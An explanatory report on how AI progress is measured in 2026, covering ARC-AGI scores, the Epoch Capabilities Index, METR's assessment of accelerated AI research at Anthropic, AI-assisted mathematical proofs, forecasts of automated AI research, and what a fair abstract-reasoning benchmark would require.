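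AI systems can complete long software tasks and still do badly on the abstract reasoning tests in ARC-AGI. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet AI systems scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, where people spent about three minutes on each test input. A year later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours but scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games took successful players a median of about eight minutes. The standard harness's limited memory explains some of that failure. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Horizons grew at a fairly steady rate throughout, so extrapolating from them would not have predicted either the 0.5% score or the sudden rise that followed.

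## Measuring pace across many benchmarks

METR's time horizons come from one collection of tasks, mostly in software. Epoch AI instead combines results from dozens of existing benchmarks into a single ability score for each model. It finds that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to show whether long-term progress has been steady.

### Why steady progress looks like a jump

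As models improve, their scores on a test usually follow an S-curve. Scores stay near zero while almost every task is too hard, climb steeply once the typical task is within reach, and flatten near the top. Suppose that ability rises by exactly 2 units a year and that the score depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year |
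|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | – |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 2 points |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 2 points |

On this test alone, AI would appear to make very little progress for a year, then improve from 12% to 88% in two years, then plateau.

A score *s* can also be converted back to a gap, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). The best ARC-AGI-3 scores with the standard harness convert to −5.3 in March 2026, −4.2 around 1 June, −2.5 on 9 July, −0.8 on 24 July and +0.5 on 3 September. Between March and June the best model gained 1.1 units, which raised the score by only one percentage point. In the middle of the scale, the same gain would have added about 27 points. Models were therefore getting better at the games in the spring, even though their scores barely rose.

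The S-curve doesn't explain the whole jump, because more than half of the six-month gain came in less than eight weeks, between 1 June and 24 July. The conversion is rough because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on efficiency and testing conditions.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

The choice of score can make progress look even more sudden. Researchers had described some abilities of language models as "emergent", meaning that small models seemed to lack them completely and larger ones suddenly had them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer.

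In a grid puzzle with 100 cells, a small gain in accuracy per cell can greatly increase the share of grids a model gets entirely right. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each cell right 95% of the time solves 0.6% of grids. At 99% per cell it solves 37%, and at 99.9% it solves 90%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they counted only fully correct answers, but the same answers showed smooth improvement when they counted how many symbols were wrong. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

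This is a good reason to distrust a sudden rise on one test as evidence of a new kind of ability. The rise can still matter, because a program with one wrong line may be useless, and users will notice when it starts to work. The example fits real grid puzzles imperfectly. A solver with the wrong rule usually gets many cells wrong at once, so its errors aren't independent, and a higher score per cell may not mean it is closer to finding the rule.

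### Putting many tests on one scale

A *capability index* estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from a large table of scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is a general version of the curve in the table above:

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

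*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a high α, so it separates models well over a narrow range of ability and then saturates. A benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard tasks takes longer to saturate.

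An example with two tests shows how the method links models that have no test in common. One test is easy and the other is hard, both have α = 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | – | −1 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | – | 50% | 4 |

A scored 27% on the easy test, which gives it an ability of −1, and B scored 88%, which gives it an ability of 2. B scored 12% on the hard test, which puts it 2 units below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4. C scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. The improvement was 3 units from A to B and 2 units from B to C, although A and C never took the same test.

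The result depends heavily on the models that link the tests. If B's developer had trained it on problems like those in the hard test, and B had scored 27% on that test, the test's estimated difficulty would fall to 3. C's estimated ability would also fall to 3, halving the step from B to C. Real indices reduce this problem by using many links. One link in Epoch AI's data is GPT-5 mini, which scored 78% on a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

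Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by minimizing the squared errors. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Only differences in ability affect the predictions, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### The trend and its break in 2024

In its latest estimate, which uses data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the highest score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models also started about 5 points higher, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the slower pace.

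The highest score in the data is 162.5 (90% interval 159 to 166), for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released in the next two months beat it. If the trend continues, the record will be about 170 at the start of 2027 (90% interval 166 to 176).

Other analyses also find that progress sped up in 2024, but they date the change differently. Ho and colleagues estimated the date from the data and got April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. However, when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

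In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight possible growth curves on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working machine learning code without outside tools, a task Epoch AI thinks developers have trained for less. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

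Since 2024 the public record on the ECI has risen at a nearly constant rate, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The ECI therefore showed only one acceleration up to the summer of 2026.

### What a single number leaves out

A single number can't represent models' different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one for identifying where photographs were taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the photographs. The researchers' tests also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and are tidier than most real work.

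The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an imprecise guide to abstract reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 are within 0.7 points of each other on the ECI, but they scored 69%, 77% and 61% on ARC-AGI-2. The gap is wider on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, although their ECI scores differ by only half a point. Differences in how the test harness ran the two models may explain some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap.

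### Whether progress sped up again

In November 2026, METR published evidence of a further acceleration at Anthropic, where its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's main judgement that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

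The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

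Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. The newer, unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller lasting acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the points well.

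When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic was also catching up. Its best public models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, when they were still 3 points behind the record. They then gained about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5, which set the record. That is 1.7 times the earlier pace, or 1.4 times if the second period ends with Claude Opus 5 six weeks later. Meanwhile, the record across all companies kept to its earlier trend. A company can speed up for a while by adopting methods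 its rivals already use, but this explanation becomes weaker once the company is in the lead.

Readers can't check the rest of METR's case. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. METR takes no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), but it depends on companies for access.

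Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, with a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

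Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

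A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to take a different view. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true, because if improvements are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up a steady pace. The situation could also have changed within the month. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is weak evidence of acceleration, since it came from an interview and included no estimate of the effect, whereas the October finding came from measurements over time.

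The two companies could be progressing at different rates, but their indices also use different tests. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up recently, although the size of the speed-up is uncertain. There is much less evidence that the whole field has sped up since the change in 2024.

### Computing power, algorithms and AI labour

A model can improve because its developer used more computing power to train it, or because better algorithms and data got more out of the same computing. Ho and colleagues separate the two with a simple equation:

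> ability = *k* × ln(training computing) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computing and *b* is the quality of the training method. They estimated *k* by comparing large and small models that a developer trained the same way, then calculated how *b* changed between leading models. On their original scale, where GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4, better methods added about 0.3 units a year.

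The forum post *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that computing has grown by a factor of three to four a year. With Ho and colleagues' average *k* of 0.168, that growth adds another 0.18 to 0.23 units a year. Together, better methods and more computing account for about 0.5 units a year, close to the best models' actual improvement of 0.55. On these figures, better methods contribute slightly more than half of the progress. They also cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year.

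The split is very uncertain. The estimates of *k* come from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range for the yearly saving runs from no saving to a factor of 50. The method also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. It counts only the computing used in training, so it treats gains from the extra computing that a reasoning model uses to answer a question as gains from better algorithms.

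AI labour works mainly by helping researchers find better algorithms, so it is not a third share to add to these two. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors had a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

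Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress. If training computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before.
2. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine.
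3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary factor may be about ten.

The tenfold figure is close to the average in informal polls at Anthropic, where staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered them on Slack without much thought. Cotra's estimate is also sensitive to its second step. If experiments matter more than labour, AI would have to speed up researchers much more than tenfold, which would make it harder to credit AI with most of the acceleration.

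Measurements of researchers' productivity give lower or less certain figures. Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be.

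A controlled trial would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment and thinks that AI now probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025. It considers its new data very weak evidence of the size of the change, partly because lower pay affected who took part and partly because it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

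### Forecasts and their milestones

METR's assessment immediately affected forecasts. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which forecasts dates for two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather keep its AI systems and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

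All the group's forecasters expect the first milestone in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of the second milestone before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates. The institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups answered on the assumption that this will happen this century.

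| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI research without human researchers | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Median expert on the panel | April and May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
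| Median superforecaster on the panel | April and May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The first milestone can come well before the others, because it concerns only one kind of work. The remaining difference is harder to explain by definitions. The AI Futures Project thinks AI might beat top experts about twenty years before the panel's date for beating the 90th percentile, which is a lower standard. The panel's question requires success in every occupation, so a single difficult one would delay the date. That could account for some of the years, but the two groups also seem to disagree about how quickly AI will improve once it does much of the research.

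Timing also explains part of the disagreement. The panel answered before ARC-AGI-3 scores rose in the summer, before OpenAI and others used AI to solve famous mathematical problems, and before METR's assessment. Its members might give earlier dates now.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on several calculations. Lifland and colleagues take METR's results to mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Counting 80% of the extra speed in the AECI trend gives roughly the same figure. Extending the recent rate of improvement in a model's research judgement puts the first milestone in July or September 2027, while extending the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff puts it in mid-2028. In the group's full simulation, the median date among runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up is February 2027.

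These calculations agree more closely than independent estimates would, because they all rely on recent data from Anthropic. If part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with rivals or training for benchmarks, most of the dates are too early. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded the runs that did not fit, but acknowledged that they had not worked out why it had been wrong.

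Some evidence for short timelines comes from outside that model. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do that work without human help.

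## Research mathematics, judgement and invention

AI went much further in mathematics in the same months. Between September and November 2026 it solved two of the most famous open problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. These results are the best evidence that AI can reason better than most people. METR's results from tasks that require judgement, also published in November, are some of the best evidence that AI still trails most people.

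### Fluid flow that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

> ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = ν∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and *f* is any outside force. The term (*u* · ∇)*u* describes how the flow carries its own motion along, which can concentrate it in smaller and smaller regions. Viscosity spreads the motion out again. The open question was whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

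Even a single number can blow up, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. If d*x*/d*t* = *x*² − 3*x* and *x* starts at 1, the damping term −3*x* outweighs *x*² and *x* shrinks towards zero. If 3 is added to the right-hand side, *x* always grows and blows up. The real equations are far harder because they link the velocities at infinitely many points. Simulations can't settle the question because they only approximate the flow and become unreliable at very high speeds.

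Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of blow-up on 8 September. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of agent time if they all ran the whole time. The proof uses a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement allows but which gives the solver extra freedom, like the push of 3 in the example.

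It is unclear how much people contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The work required finding a description of the flow that holds at every scale as the motion shrinks, because no list of computed cases reaches the moment of blow-up. If Buckmaster is right, some of that idea came from outside OpenAI's system.

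On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, which Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). AI assisted heavily with this proof too.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error of the standard estimate to roughly a million.

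The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar problem, counting the solutions of an equation in finite number systems. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The repeats, called *multiplicity*, make the limit tight. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by taking derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives, so the method seemed to lack its main tool when applied to primes.

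By Alpöge's account, the main steps took about six weeks. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and worked out which full-scale setting resembled it. One clue was a published OpenAI result, which Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. Claude then proposed a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. To count primes up to *X*, the chain needs about √*X* lifts, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge says that by the end Claude was well ahead, in an area of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered.

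This account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. If it is accurate, Claude took a very abstract step, similar to the one required in letter-string problems with a scrambled alphabet, where a solver has to apply a familiar rule to an unfamiliar order. In those problems the new order is given, but Claude had to work out what multiplicity does in Stepanov's argument and find something in another part of mathematics that could do the same job.

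### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of code, about 17 million lines, with no paper. The code is in Lean, a language that allows a small program called a *kernel* to check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks, which finished without errors a day after the announcement:

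- All the files compiled.
- The final theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's kernel accepted every file when it replayed the proof.
- A second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

A kernel can't confirm that a theorem written in Lean means what mathematicians think it means, so Rubinstein also explains why the five main theorems express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted this version.

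Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page working draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, but does not fully prove any of them. Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was correct before anyone had written a complete, readable account of why it works.

Mathematics without such formal checks is less reliable. On 6 October OpenAI released results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others. The faulty argument presumably had no complete formal version, since the proof checker's kernel would have rejected it.

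### Tasks without an answer key

METR's November update included tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR staff judged the designs. Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, finding a task that measures it and foreseeing how a model might pass without the ability being tested. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful.

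The models had improved, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is a competent proposal and METR would use only an excellent one. The failure would also look less serious if METR staff would reject most proposals from people, which they may well do.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of rated arguments. METR (2026) also used LMCA when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release, alongside a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest can be scored by time, but philosophical arguments have no comparable measure, so models are presumably scored against human ratings. If so, a model would lose points for disagreeing with the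 raters even when it had good reasons.

In another of METR's tasks, called Sunlight, an agent must do open-ended research and write a report. METR (2026) used it to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release.

Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The rate of this improvement is difficult to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks and that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

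METR had seen a similar pattern in its study of how AI companies use agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify, as in looking for security flaws or speeding up code. They did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to anticipate what an opponent would do.

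### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI reported a similar gap two days before METR, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. Its models did worse on work that employees gave them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. The Rundown AI gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a delegated research task without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
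|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate at least doubled for both task lengths, although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Applying METR's formula to the two October figures, using the middle of each range, gives a time horizon of about 2.2 hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR measured on its own tasks.

METR and OpenAI may be counting hours differently. METR counts the hours a capable newcomer would need, and in its own test newcomers took five to 18 times as long as regular staff. If OpenAI counts the hours of researchers who know the company's code, that difference alone could account for the whole twelvefold gap, so the gap may not be strong evidence that models lack something real research requires.

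The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, released in September. However, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

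### Whether automatic checking explains the gap

The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the answers. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 100,000 marked attempts. A proof checker can mark attempted proofs without human help. But if a researcher needs half an hour to judge each proposed evaluation, marking 100,000 of them takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Even then, the researcher can only guess how useful each evaluation would be.

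Automatic checking also helps after training. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. Ten thousand independent attempts are almost certain to include a correct proof, and a checker will find it. If the attempts were evaluations instead, somebody would have to read all ten thousand to find the good ones. AI would therefore have a large advantage in mathematics over evaluation even if its training had covered both equally well.

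The results of 2026 give a rough test of the explanation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

| Task | Goal stated in advance | Software can check the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs | Yes | Yes | Solved |
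| ARC-AGI-3 | No | Yes | 100% with the provider adapter |
| Complex inference coding | Yes | Largely | 25% success |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Yes | No | Worse than people |
| Designing AI evaluations | Only in outline | No | None judged useful |

Being able to check the work appears to matter more than having a clear goal. In ARC-AGI-3 the model has to discover the goal, but the game shows when a level is complete, and the best models do very well. Models still trail people at scoring arguments, even though the instruction is clear. Inference coding is an exception, because models find it hard even though engineers can run the code and measure its speed and accuracy. Some checkable work is evidently hard for other reasons, such as the size of the software or knowledge that only its developers have.

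Mathematics also involves judgements that a checker can't make. A kernel can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts, there was no finished proof to check, so the choice depended on a sense of which direction was promising. Reinforcement learning can teach this sense indirectly, because better choices lead to more completed proofs. Some of this skill may carry over to research without a checker, which would help explain why models are improving at designing evaluations. So the explanation accounts well for where AI is strongest, but it doesn't imply that models can't learn judgement.

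### The invention gap

The ARC Prize Foundation calls the remaining weakness an "invention gap". Faisal reports that in its December results the foundation credited frontier AI with the ability to work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. The foundation cited the forced Navier–Stokes proof and the Riemann proof as examples. In its view, these proofs use the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. It is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas, and plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027.

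One reply is that a hard proof can itself require a new idea. However precise the problem is, the solver has to invent a concept if the existing ones aren't enough. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, for example, and mathematicians still haven't proved it.

The Riemann proof supports this reply. Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, but using a long chain of lifts in place of multiplicity was new, and Alpöge credits the length of the chain to Claude. "Exhaustively" also poorly describes six weeks in which a mathematician and a model developed an analogy. It better describes the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, although running many agents doesn't rule out a new idea.

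In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argue that the summer's AI results in mathematics were less novel than they appeared. The dispute over the forced Navier–Stokes proof partly supports their argument in that case, because the proof's central method may have come from other people's work. The article is about the summer's results, so it doesn't address the Riemann proof.

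The proofs also do not refute all of the foundation's claim. Alpöge had guided the search to a setting where the missing piece was something that behaved like multiplicity, so it was already clear what Claude's invention had to do. Mathematicians also invent concepts before any stated problem requires them, and decide which questions deserve years of work. Neither proof shows AI doing this. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer to testing this because it requires deciding which questions are worth asking, but METR staff found none of the model's designs useful.

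This suggests that the gap lies more in choosing problems than in having new ideas. It may also be narrowing, judging by Opus 5.5's result and Codex's part in GPT-6.2 Astra. A benchmark for invention will face the same difficulty as METR. If a program can identify good inventions, developers can also use it to train their models. If only people can identify them, each test will be slow and its result will depend on who judges it.

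## What a benchmark would have to show

To show that machines reason abstractly as well as people, a benchmark would have to support a claim like this:

> The system does at least as well as a stated share of people tested under the same conditions on abstract reasoning problems it has not practised, and it does so by working out the rules.

Each part of this claim can be false even when the score is high, so each needs its own safeguard.

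### New tasks and a stated human line

The best evidence that a model has not practised a task is that the task was written after the model's training ended. Secrecy is a weaker safeguard, because a hidden task may still resemble the training puzzles. Developers also keep the methods that score well on a popular benchmark and drop the others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gradually fits methods to the benchmark, even when developers act in good faith. New tasks therefore need new kinds of rule as well as new grids or games, and designers need to replace the tasks after a few rounds of testing.

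The human comparison has to specify which people took part and how many of them the system beat. Otherwise a company can choose whichever human score its model exceeds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting the percentage that the system outperforms.

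Measuring a high percentile requires a large sample. If testers recruit 100 people at random, there is a 37% chance that none is in the top 1% of the population. They need about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%. Each person must also complete enough tasks to get a reliable individual score, and participants in the ARC-AGI studies did not.

### The same conditions for people and machines

A comparison is unfair if one side has more information or a better memory, as the dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness showed. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools.

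They also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose a system's parts and people never use the model on its own. But a tool can replace the ability under test. If a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test shows only that it can search. In a test of abstract reasoning, a notebook seems fair if people may use one too, but a program that contains the rules of similar games seems unfair.

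Limits on attempts guard against lucky guesses. A program that finds the right answer once in 20 independent tries will solve about 10% of tasks if it gets two attempts, and 92% if it gets fifty. Practice on the test itself can also inflate scores. *Tycho* (2026), which describes a harness of that name, lists several perfect scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, including one from routes that a system found over repeated attempts. The human baseline comes from first-time players, so that score compares a system that had practised the games with people who had not.

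A cost limit helps prevent systems from succeeding through a huge search instead of insight. One natural limit is what people are paid to do the same tasks. Testers can also publish a second score without the limit, since an expensive success still shows that a system can do the task.

Testers should also state the required success rate. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reports in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that the length of work GPT-6 Astra can complete alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

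### Evidence of the rule, in more than one format

Studies have found that models sometimes reach the right answer by the wrong rule. A benchmark can guard against this by asking for the rule in words or as a program, or by using more test inputs. A shortcut that gives the right output in half of all cases will pass a task with one test input half the time, but a task with ten independent inputs only once in 1,024 times. Designers can do even better by choosing inputs on which the most likely wrong rules give different outputs from the correct rule.

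Success in a single format may reflect skill at that format. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A benchmark of abstract reasoning would need to present the same rules in several ways, such as pictures, symbols and games, and include at least one format that developers have not seen. People should take every version too, because if their scores fall as much as the model's, the new format is probably just harder.

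### How many tasks are enough

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its designers could have written, so part of any score is luck. The usual 95% margin for a score *p* on *n* independent tasks is:

> margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

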